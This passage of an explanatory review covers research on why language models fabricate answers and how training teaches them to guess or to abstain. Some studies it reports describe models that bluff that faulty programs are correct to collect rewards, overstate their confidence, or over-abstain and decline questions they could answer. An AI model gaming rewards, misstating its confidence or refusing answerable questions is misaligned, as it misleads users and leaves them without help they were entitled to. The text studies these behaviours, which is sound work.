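Nguyen and colleagues studied how a model's internal signals add up to a choice between answering and abstaining. They used the ten open models and three question sets described earlier, with 1,000 questions from each set. Before a model produces its first token, it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit, from which it computes the token's probability. The researchers defined a margin:

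Δ = highest logit of any token that starts an answer − highest logit of any token that starts an abstention

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the top answering token was about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one.

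Here the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. It averaged 0.811 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, with a range of 0.640 to 0.913, so the models responded differently to the two kinds of question. But a margin can be lower than usual and still be above zero, as it was for the 27% of unanswerable questions mentioned earlier. The models also leaned toward abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions in the held-out half of the data.

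To find the source of the margin, Nguyen and colleagues scaled the output that each of the model's components adds to a running total. The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token's information separately. Each component's scaling factor ranged from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). The researchers adjusted all the factors together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

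They did this once with pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn every dial down. They classed a component as promoting an answer if its dial stayed up despite the downward pressure, and as promoting abstention if its dial stayed down despite the upward pressure. In the median model, only 5.2% of the components met either test. Nguyen and colleagues call this group the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

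The answer-promoting components were generally in earlier layers. On unanswerable questions, the margin grew through the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ended up answering or abstaining. It then fell sharply when the model abstained. Nguyen and colleagues therefore see these fabrications as a failure of control, in which the model registers that a question is unanswerable but the correction comes late and is too weak.

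Their interventions support only part of this account. Amplifying the components that promote abstention by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying them 1,000 times didn't eliminate answers to unanswerable questions.

When the answer-promoting components were removed, models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%), the opposite of what the components' name suggests. The models also became worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. The components therefore seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, rather than simply promoting answers.

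### What the decision rule gained

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to use the circuit's activity to decide when to abstain. On held-out questions it made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the margin alone. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, beat the margin by 10.6 percentage points. A network that used the same number of components from outside the circuit averaged 69.4%, so the choice of components mattered. But HaMI, an existing detector that uses the model's full activations, reached 79.2%, so developers can get most of the benefit without identifying the circuit.

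Much of the improvement came from reducing false abstentions, which the new rule cut from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published averages imply that half the test questions were answerable, so the rate of answers to unanswerable questions fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%. A stricter cut-off would prevent more of these answers but also bring back some false abstentions.

An AUROC of 0.811 shows a difference between groups of questions, but it doesn't establish that the model had a warning sign on each question it got wrong. At the researchers' cut-off, the rule still allowed answers to about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. A better detector might find a signal for some of those, but there may be no signal for others. This weakens the claim that a model which fabricates an answer had registered its ignorance.

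The rule carried over to new questions better than the early classifiers did. Without retraining on the new sets, it beat the margin on HotPotQA and SelfAware in all 24 tests, by an average of 6.9 points. Those tests included two larger models (27 and 35 billion parameters), for which the researchers had to identify a new circuit. However, the new sets resemble the old ones. HotPotQA is similar to MuSiQue, and SelfAware is similar to Known-Unknown Questions.

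All the models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The study covers only unanswerable questions, so it doesn't address wrong answers to answerable ones.

### Wrong answers held with high confidence

A signal of ignorance is least useful when the model is confidently wrong. Hongshen Xu and colleagues (2025) studied such errors on ordinary factual questions in *Delusions of Large Language Models*. They call a wrong answer a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it is higher than its average confidence in its correct answers. This definition requires only a high confidence score, although the psychiatric term suggests a belief.

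The researchers measured confidence in several ways. The table shows the share of each model's wrong answers on TriviaQA that counted as high-confidence errors. The last column uses one of the two prompts they used to ask models for a confidence figure.

| Model | Token probability | Agreement between repeated answers | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
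| Mistral 7B | 31.7% | 17.1% | 42.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.8% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.4% | 41.9% | 71.9% | 29.8% |

The wide range for each model shows that "high confidence" depends heavily on the measure. Mistral's 91.8% more likely reflects a tendency to state high confidence in almost every answer than real confidence in its wrong ones. When Xu and colleagues combined token probability, agreement and P(True), the share fell to between 17% and 44%. A system that declines only when confidence is low would still give too many wrong answers.

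The agreement column matters most for semantic entropy, which also relies on agreement between answers. Llama 3.3 70B answered 17.4% of the questions wrongly, compared with 28.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. But 53.2% of the larger model's errors had above-average agreement, compared with 20.1% of the smaller model's. The difference between the two sizes of Qwen was smaller but in the same direction. If this pattern holds, better models will make fewer errors, but repeating the question will expose a smaller share of them.

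In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy did about equally well on models from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, with no such decline. The two studies used different models and scores, so we can't tell from them how well the method would work on current commercial models.

High-confidence errors were also harder to correct through prompting. When prompts encouraged honesty, models were less likely to decline questions they had gotten wrong with high confidence than other questions they had gotten wrong. When asked to reconsider, they were more likely to repeat high-confidence errors than other errors.

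Confident errors come partly from the training data. Xu and colleagues trained models on facts about fictional entities and added wrong answers. High-confidence errors increased most when the added answers repeated the same mistakes, and the models were less likely to become confident in any one wrong answer when the mistakes varied.

Some confident errors appeared even without added mistakes. For each of these errors, the training data contained an average of 27 similar questions with the same answer as the error. Retraining without the closest matches reduced high-confidence errors from 0.7% to 0.1% of the questions. A model can apparently learn the correct answer to one question and confidently give it for a similar question, where it is wrong.

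The models showed little sign of doubt when they made these errors, but outside information corrected many of them. When Xu and colleagues gave three of the models 20 retrieved passages with each TriviaQA question, the number of high-confidence errors fell by 65–72%.

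## Training experiments: how later training can teach a model to guess

To find out where a model's readiness to answer comes from, researchers change the training and compare the resulting models, because measurements on a finished model can't show this. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example questions with good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's own replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

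### Schulman's account

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead developer of ChatGPT, proposed an influential explanation in a talk at UC Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, he compared a pretrained model's knowledge to a graph of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to use that graph.

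Suppose a training example pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already has that fact, it learns to give information it has. Another example pairs a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo with the answer "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, this example teaches the model to make up a title when it lacks the information, even though "Solo" is correct.

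The people who write the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on the replies of a larger model that has learned more facts. He thought fine-tuning could teach a model how to express doubt but not when. Reinforcement learning could teach it when, because the scores depend on the model's own answers.

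If Schulman is right, fine-tuning on unknown facts should produce more false answers, and changing the answers in those examples to "I don't know" should produce more abstentions.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first worked out which facts a model had already learned. They asked the pretrained version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, questions built from Wikidata, using ten different prompts for each question. For each prompt, they recorded the model's top answer (produced by always picking the most probable token) and 16 answers chosen with some randomness.

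| Category | How the model answered | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Top answer right with every prompt | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Top answer right with some prompts | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but a random one sometimes was | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
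| Unknown | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on new questions.

The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when a copy had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Leaving the unknown facts out of the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes, the copies had learned everything in their training sets, and those trained on more unknown facts did worse on the new questions.

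A simple equation fits these results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the copy has learned so far. If half the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy actually fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The losses included facts that the model had known well, as the table shows for copies trained on a single category.

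| Training facts | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best stopping point | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes over unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the highly known questions wrong, although it had answered all of them correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning.

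Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question that the training set didn't contain. For example, learning where a place is could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for Schulman's account, in which the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge.

However, these copies answered every test question, so they couldn't become more likely to answer. The experiment shows that a model gets more answers wrong after learning facts that were new to it, but forgetting could explain that just as well as a habit of guessing.

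### Guessing or forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to separate the two explanations. They first reproduced the earlier result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model's accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed level.

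They then trained the model on between 1,000 and 1 million invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds give the model equal practice at answering questions about unfamiliar places, so any damage from a habit of guessing should be the same for both.

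Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with random labels. In a further test with 10,000 places, Kaplan and colleagues varied how closely the names resembled real ones across four levels. Accuracy fell more as the resemblance increased, by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points.

Their explanation is that the model stores new and old facts in the same place. Let k_new and k_old be the lists of numbers that represent a new name and an old one inside the model. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of "Greece" as the answer for Milan changes by roughly

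η × A × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the size of the training step, A is how strongly the new example favors "Greece", and the product in brackets measures how much the two names overlap. Bergadena overlaps heavily with Milan, so the model may start placing Milan in Greece. A random label hardly overlaps with it at all.

Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the loss by penalizing the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of a copy saved early in fine-tuning. The model still learned the new facts almost as well, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only about 2 points. It got the same practice at answering unknown questions, so that practice can't have caused most of the original loss.

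This is strong evidence that the errors on known facts come mainly from forgetting. But Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy only on facts the model had known, so their results don't test Schulman's account on facts it never learned. That case matters most, because it is the one a user may face when asking about an obscure person.

### Copying the replies to unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied that case. They argue that a model struggles to learn the separate answers to unfamiliar training questions, because it has no related knowledge to connect them to. It can still reduce its training loss by learning what those answers have in common. The best it can do without using the question is a single distribution of replies:

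P_unf = the P that minimizes Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer or scoring rule for example i, and L is the loss. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a question is unfamiliar.

They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved toward equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second toward 50% B and 50% C.

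With trivia questions, they fine-tuned three models:

- One learned the true answer to every question, and gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- Another learned to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and abstained more and more often as the test questions became less familiar.
- The last saw equally many "I don't know" replies, but on randomly chosen questions. How often it abstained didn't depend on whether the question was familiar.

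The random version serves as a control. It shows that the model learns when to abstain only if the "I don't know" examples match the gaps in its knowledge, regardless of how many there are. This supports Schulman's account much more directly than the loss of old facts does.

Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which the model did not know half the answers, and replaced those answers with "I don't know." The table shows their results converted to shares of all test questions.

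| Unknown examples taught | Training length | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Best stopping point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| The true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the best stopping point, the change removed about three fifths of the wrong answers but also nearly 7 right answers per 100 questions. Longer training did little further harm.

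### When the reward favors an answer

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to guess or to abstain, depending on how responses are scored. Kang and colleagues trained two models, giving each 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns 5p − 3 points on average. For the first model, abstaining also earned −3, so guessing was better than abstaining whenever it had any chance of being right. For the second, abstaining earned 0, so answering was better only when p was above 60%. On unfamiliar questions, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained.

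Developers who train models to reason often give a point for a correct final answer and nothing for anything else, which rewards guessing, as most benchmarks do. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used this kind of reward to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, telling them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

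All four models declined less often after the training. For example, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B declined 30% of unanswerable math word problems before the training and 8% after. Shi and colleagues report reductions of more than 80%, but these are relative to rates that were already low.

In one test problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The altered version omits the original's condition that the numbers start at 1. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered that the erased number was 37.

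Shi and colleagues repeated the training but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. The table compares the two kinds of training.

| Model | Declined unanswerable math word problems | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Solved grade-school math problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
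| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The factual results do not establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge, even outside mathematics. The paper reports accuracy on answerable math problems but not on answerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100% in the third column. The test also counted only an exact "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that pointed out the missing number in other words got no credit.

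The size of the rewards can also determine whether a model stays honest. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether short programs were correct. Answering "correct" always earned b points, even for a faulty program, while answering "buggy" earned r points only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail. If a model finds such an input with probability p, calling a faulty program "buggy" earns more points on average than calling it "correct" when pr > b. One of the models started with a p of 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b for the honest answer to earn more.

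In seven sets of experiments, including one on abstention, no model collapsed into the easy answer when pr/b started above 1. However, too large a reward for answering "buggy" caused a different error. At a ratio of 3, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

In the abstention experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded their model for the easy reply "I don't know" as well as for correct solutions to school math problems, which it solved about 70% of the time. When the reward for abstaining was too high, the model attempted at most 20% of the problems. In a separate logic task, a probe could still read the right answer from the activations of a model that had learned to bluff, so the training had changed the model's replies without erasing the information.

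### Rewarding false statements along the way

Reasoning models can also learn new falsehoods from their own text. Training that rewards a model only for a correct final answer also reinforces everything the model wrote before that answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after writing that the mountain is in Arizona.

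Researchers trained six open models with up to 30 billion parameters on factual questions, and collected false statements from reasoning that had led to right answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question to test whether training made the models more likely to choose it. Later in training, the models chose the false statements 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions that weren't in the training. The increase was just as large for false statements that the models had immediately corrected. Rewarding a false statement also made the models 7.23% less likely to abstain on it later.

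An increase of about 5 points is modest, and choosing a falsehood from a list isn't the same as stating one unprompted. But roughly a quarter to a half of the reasoning sentences contained false statements. The effect was strongest on the hardest training questions, where a model most needs to abstain.

### What raters and reward models prefer

No program can check most replies in ordinary conversation, so developers ask people to compare pairs of replies. They then train a reward model to predict which reply people will prefer, and train the chat model to produce replies that score highly. Schulman warned that this process rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right", because raters may lack the information to check a claim.

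*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I'm certain", and phrases that weaken it, such as "I think". A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and strengthened ones 0.82. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), weakened statements scored below zero. Human raters also chose plain statements slightly more often than strengthened ones. The bias is therefore against expressing doubt, and a false statement can benefit from it without including a phrase like "I'm certain".

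Models trained on human feedback used more phrases that express certainty than phrases that express doubt, while pretrained and instruction-tuned models did the opposite. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that when replies included a confidence score, every reward model it tested rated replies with high scores above those with low scores. It also found that models overstated their confidence after training on human feedback.

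The evidence on calibration is mixed. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites a 2023 study in which training on human feedback worsened the calibration of the models' token probabilities but improved that of their stated confidence percentages. These studies also measure how models express confidence, and a model can drop "I think" from its replies without making more errors.

Kang and colleagues found that reward models can directly encourage false answers. They trained one on data in which every unfamiliar answer was correct, and it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar answers, including wrong ones. A chat model trained with those scores would be rewarded for inventing details about obscure people. In experiments with biographies and plot summaries, scoring unfamiliar claims too high did more harm than scoring them too low.

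### Later training that reduces guessing

Later training with instruction tuning and human feedback can improve abstention. In Liu and colleagues' UnknownBench tests, the chat version of Llama 2 13B separated answerable from unanswerable questions far better than the pretrained version, although the comparison can't show which kind of training helped. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training, by contrast, reduced abstention.

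Reinforcement learning can also reduce guessing. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded Qwen3-8B for avoiding claims that retrieved documents contradicted. The model had rarely abstained before, but after training it declined 55.2% of PopQA's questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. That means it answered about 18% of all questions correctly, slightly fewer than before, but gave far fewer wrong answers.

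Even a reward for right answers alone can help a model produce facts it already has. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 23.5% to 31.4% on PopQA. Accuracy on SimpleQA's harder questions fell slightly, from 5.4% to 4.7%. With scores under 6%, the model probably lacks most of the facts needed for these questions, and training it to answer can't supply them.

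Studies of reasoning models seem to conflict. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) argues that rewarding only the final answer increases false statements. But in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), four models became more accurate on TriviaQA and SimpleQA after fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Only models trained without one of these stages got worse. The second study measured accuracy, which can rise because a model knows more or because it guesses more.

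### From small models to commercial ones

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, because researchers outside the large companies can afford to train them repeatedly. The best evidence from a much larger model is a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that R1 abstained far less often than V3 and was only modestly accurate on the extra questions it attempted. This matches the results from small models, but R1's training differed from V3's in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

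The fine-tuning results are harder to apply to current chatbots. Gekhman and colleagues saw serious damage only when training continued for many passes beyond the best stopping point. They also note that Meta chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 to match what the model already knew, so at least one large developer has acted on the problem. A larger model will also know more of the facts in a given set of examples, so fewer of them will be new to it.

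A model either knows a one-word answer or doesn't, but a biography can mix 20 facts it knows with one it doesn't. Training the model to replace the whole biography with "I don't know" would teach it to withhold the 20 facts it knows. Gekhman and colleagues didn't test their methods on long answers, and Schulman thought long answers were harder to score because most of them mix true and false statements.

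Developers could settle much of this by repeating the stage-by-stage Tülu 3 comparison on their own commercial models and counting abstentions separately. GPT-5 improved at handling missing images and broken tools, which suggests that commercial models, too, can learn to abstain through rewards.

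## Training models to abstain: the argument from the findings, the methods and the results

Papers on abstention usually start from the finding that models fabricate answers, and conclude that developers should train them to say "I don't know". Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) made this argument early, in *R-Tuning*. Like Schulman, they argued that fine-tuning a model on answers it hasn't learned teaches it to guess. They also noted that nothing teaches a model to say "I don't know" if it never sees the phrase in training. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, described declining to answer when the model doesn't know the answer as a crucial way to reduce hallucinations.

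The conclusion depends on four premises:

- **Models fabricate when they lack the answer.** They often do, as the tests with invented names show. But models also misread documents, repeat misconceptions and get wrong facts that they have learned, and training them to admit ignorance does little about those errors.
- **Something reveals the ignorance.** Disagreement between repeated answers and activity inside the model both help to predict errors, but neither catches all of them. Models give some wrong answers with high confidence.
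- **A wrong answer costs more than no answer.** This is true of a drug dose and false in a pub quiz, so it depends on the use and not on the model.
- **The habit carries over to new questions.** A model could learn to decline questions that merely resemble the ones it declined in training. The experiments below give mixed results on this.

Training also has to work better than simpler measures, such as a prompt that permits the model to decline to answer or a filter that withholds low-confidence answers.

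### Sorting questions by what the model gets right

R-Tuning builds its training examples from the model's own performance:

1. The pretrained model answers every question in the fine-tuning set once.
2. A program compares the answers with the answer key and separates the questions the model got right from those it got wrong.
3. The researchers write out the correct answer to every question and add a prompt asking whether the model is sure. The reply is "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong.
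4. They fine-tune the model on all of these examples.

In this main version, the model answers each question and then rates how sure it is, and an operator can discard the answers it rates as unsure. The model doesn't learn to withhold answers, even though the paper's subtitle mentions saying "I don't know". The training still teaches it to state facts it hadn't learned, now with a warning attached to each. A variant replaces those facts with an expression of uncertainty.

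Zhang and colleagues trained models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on half the subjects in two question sets, ParaRel (factual questions) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), and tested them on the other half. The table shows average precision on the held-out subjects. This score is high when the answers a model is most confident about are right.

| Model | ParaRel, ordinary fine-tuning | ParaRel, R-Tuning | MMLU, ordinary fine-tuning | MMLU, R-Tuning |
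|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 68.4 | 69.4 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 78.1 | 74.6 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 64.1 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 77.4 |

R-Tuning did better in four of the six comparisons. Its advantage was largest for the biggest model, the 13B one, although on ParaRel that is partly because ordinary fine-tuning worked much worse for that model than for the 7B one. Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. These scores support that claim for the 13B model, but not clearly for the smaller ones.

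The R-Tuning paper also tested the models on questions that have no answer. After R-Tuning, LLaMA 7B declined 96.6% of questions with false premises and 99.2% of questions about invented concepts. After ordinary fine-tuning, it declined 18.4% and 20.6%, even though the prompt explicitly allowed it to refuse. But declining was the correct response to every question in these tests, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

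### How a label can be wrong

R-Tuning labels each question after a single attempt, so luck affects the labels. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with four options each. It has learned the answers to 60 and picks a letter at random for the other 40. About 10 of those guesses will be right, and R-Tuning will label them "I am sure". If the model also answers 3 of the 60 questions it knows incorrectly, those will be labeled "I am unsure". Ten of the 67 examples labeled "I am sure" would therefore teach the model to claim certainty about a guess.

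Asking each question several times reduces the role of luck, but researchers still have to decide how many right answers count as knowing. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked ten times to name a dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings* and gives the right answer, Gimli, three times. In one of the paper's main experiments, a single right answer in ten was enough for a question to count as known. Cheng and colleagues required all ten to be right, so the Gimli question would count as unknown under their rule.

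The table shows how often each rule would label a question "known", assuming that every attempt is an independent random draw.

| Model's chance of being right | One attempt | At least 1 right in 10 | All 10 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 35% |

The lenient rule trains the model to answer many questions it will usually get wrong, while the strict rule trains it to decline about two thirds of the questions it would get right nine times in ten. Giving the model more attempts at each question doesn't remove the need to choose a cut-off, because the cut-off reflects how much a wrong answer matters. The researcher chooses it before training starts, and users of the model may never learn what it was.

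### Ten attempts per question

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and compared several ways of using the ten attempts. The simplest pairs each known question with a correct answer and each unknown one with an apology. Two others add the model's confidence to the known answers, as a percentage or in words. The last keeps all ten attempts as separate examples but replaces the wrong ones with apologies, so the training data for the Gimli question contains three correct answers and seven apologies.

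They measured false abstention by counting the questions that the original model answered correctly and the new model declined. They also counted how many questions the new model declined among those that neither version got right.

| Version | Declined, when neither version was right | False abstentions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Original model, prompt permits declining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
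| Fine-tuned on correct answers only | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Apologies for unknown questions | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Same, with confidence as a percentage | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| Same, with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All ten attempts | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

A prompt alone was a poor substitute for training. It lowered accuracy by nine points, and the model still answered two thirds of the questions it should have declined. Three of the four trained versions did better than the prompted model on all three measures. The accuracy figures are slightly too high because a reply that apologizes and then gives the right answer counts as correct.

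On a set of questions drawn from Natural Questions, the version trained on all ten attempts falsely abstained on 24.4% of those it had been able to answer, compared with 15.9% on TriviaQA. Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, designed so that the model couldn't know the answers. The version trained only with apologies declined 34.2% of these, while the versions that learned from degrees of confidence declined 80–87%. Training on a simple split between known and unknown questions seems to have taught the model less about the limits of its knowledge.

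Training to abstain had little effect on other tasks. When GPT-4 rated replies to requests such as summaries and creative writing on a ten-point scale, the original model averaged 8.62, and two of the trained versions averaged 8.61 and 8.56.

### Teaching the model not to decline too often

Cheng and colleagues applied their stricter rule to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, also on TriviaQA. After fine-tuning, the model declined most of the questions it couldn't answer, but it also began declining questions it could answer.

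They reduced this problem by training on pairs of replies. For a known question, the better reply was the correct answer and the worse one was "I don't know", so the model saw false abstentions marked as mistakes, which never happens in ordinary fine-tuning. For an unknown question, the better reply was "I don't know" and the worse one was the model's own wrong answer.

In Cheng and colleagues' best result, the model either correctly answered a question it knew or declined one it didn't on 78.96% of the test questions. This figure is hard to interpret because the strict rule counts every question that the model missed even once in ten attempts as one to decline, so a model that declined everything would get credit for all of those. The combined figure generally rose as they made the rule stricter. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 5.8% higher than the small one after the same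 fine-tuning.

In another version, they combined the training sets from all ten possible cut-offs and put a confidence level in front of each question. A user can then make the model more or less cautious by changing that level, without retraining it.

### Labels from disagreement

Zhang and colleagues also tried labels that don't require an answer key. They had the model answer each question ten times and computed the entropy of its answers. This method is similar to semantic entropy but doesn't use a second model to group the answers by meaning. They labeled the half of the questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure" and the rest "I am sure".

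Always labeling half the questions "unsure" creates errors. If a model knows 80 answers out of 100, at least 30 of those 80 will be wrongly labeled "unsure". The method also misses wrong answers that the model repeats every time, as semantic entropy does.

Even so, training on these labels gave higher scores than training on labels based on the answer key in all six ParaRel comparisons, but in only two of the six on MMLU. It also gave higher scores in all twelve comparisons than fine-tuning a model normally and then measuring how much its answers disagree at test time. The trained model needs only one answer and one rating, while measuring disagreement takes ten answers. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that learning to predict its own uncertainty also improves how a model represents easy questions.

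### Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones

All of these methods fix the labels before training begins. Reinforcement learning can instead score the model's answers during training. *TruthRL* (Zhepei Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right, because the average score for an answer with a chance p of being right is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

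The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model reply to the same question several times and makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. An abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, so in a group with one of each, the abstention is above average and training encourages it. In a group with one abstention and one right answer, the abstention is below average and training discourages it. Whether training encourages abstention therefore depends on whether the model can answer the question.

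A reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer can't teach a model to abstain rather than answer wrongly, because it scores both the same. A group of replies that contains only abstentions and wrong answers therefore has no effect on training. When another reply in the group is right, the reward discourages abstention. In the TruthRL experiments, this reward soon reduced abstentions almost to zero.

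The 50% threshold is approximate in practice. TruthRL uses standard GRPO, which also divides each score by the spread of scores in its group, and Bottman and Oblomkov note that this shifts the threshold.

The TruthRL researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. They also ran two older methods. In their version of R-Tuning, the model tried each question 256 times and was trained to say "I don't know" only if every attempt failed. Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, a 2024 method, rewards the model according to what it knows. The table shows results without retrieval, averaged over the four sets. The last column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

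| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning, *TruthRL* version | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Knowledge feedback | 24.9% | 34.7% | 40.4% |
| Reward of +1 or −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL (+1, 0 or −1) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

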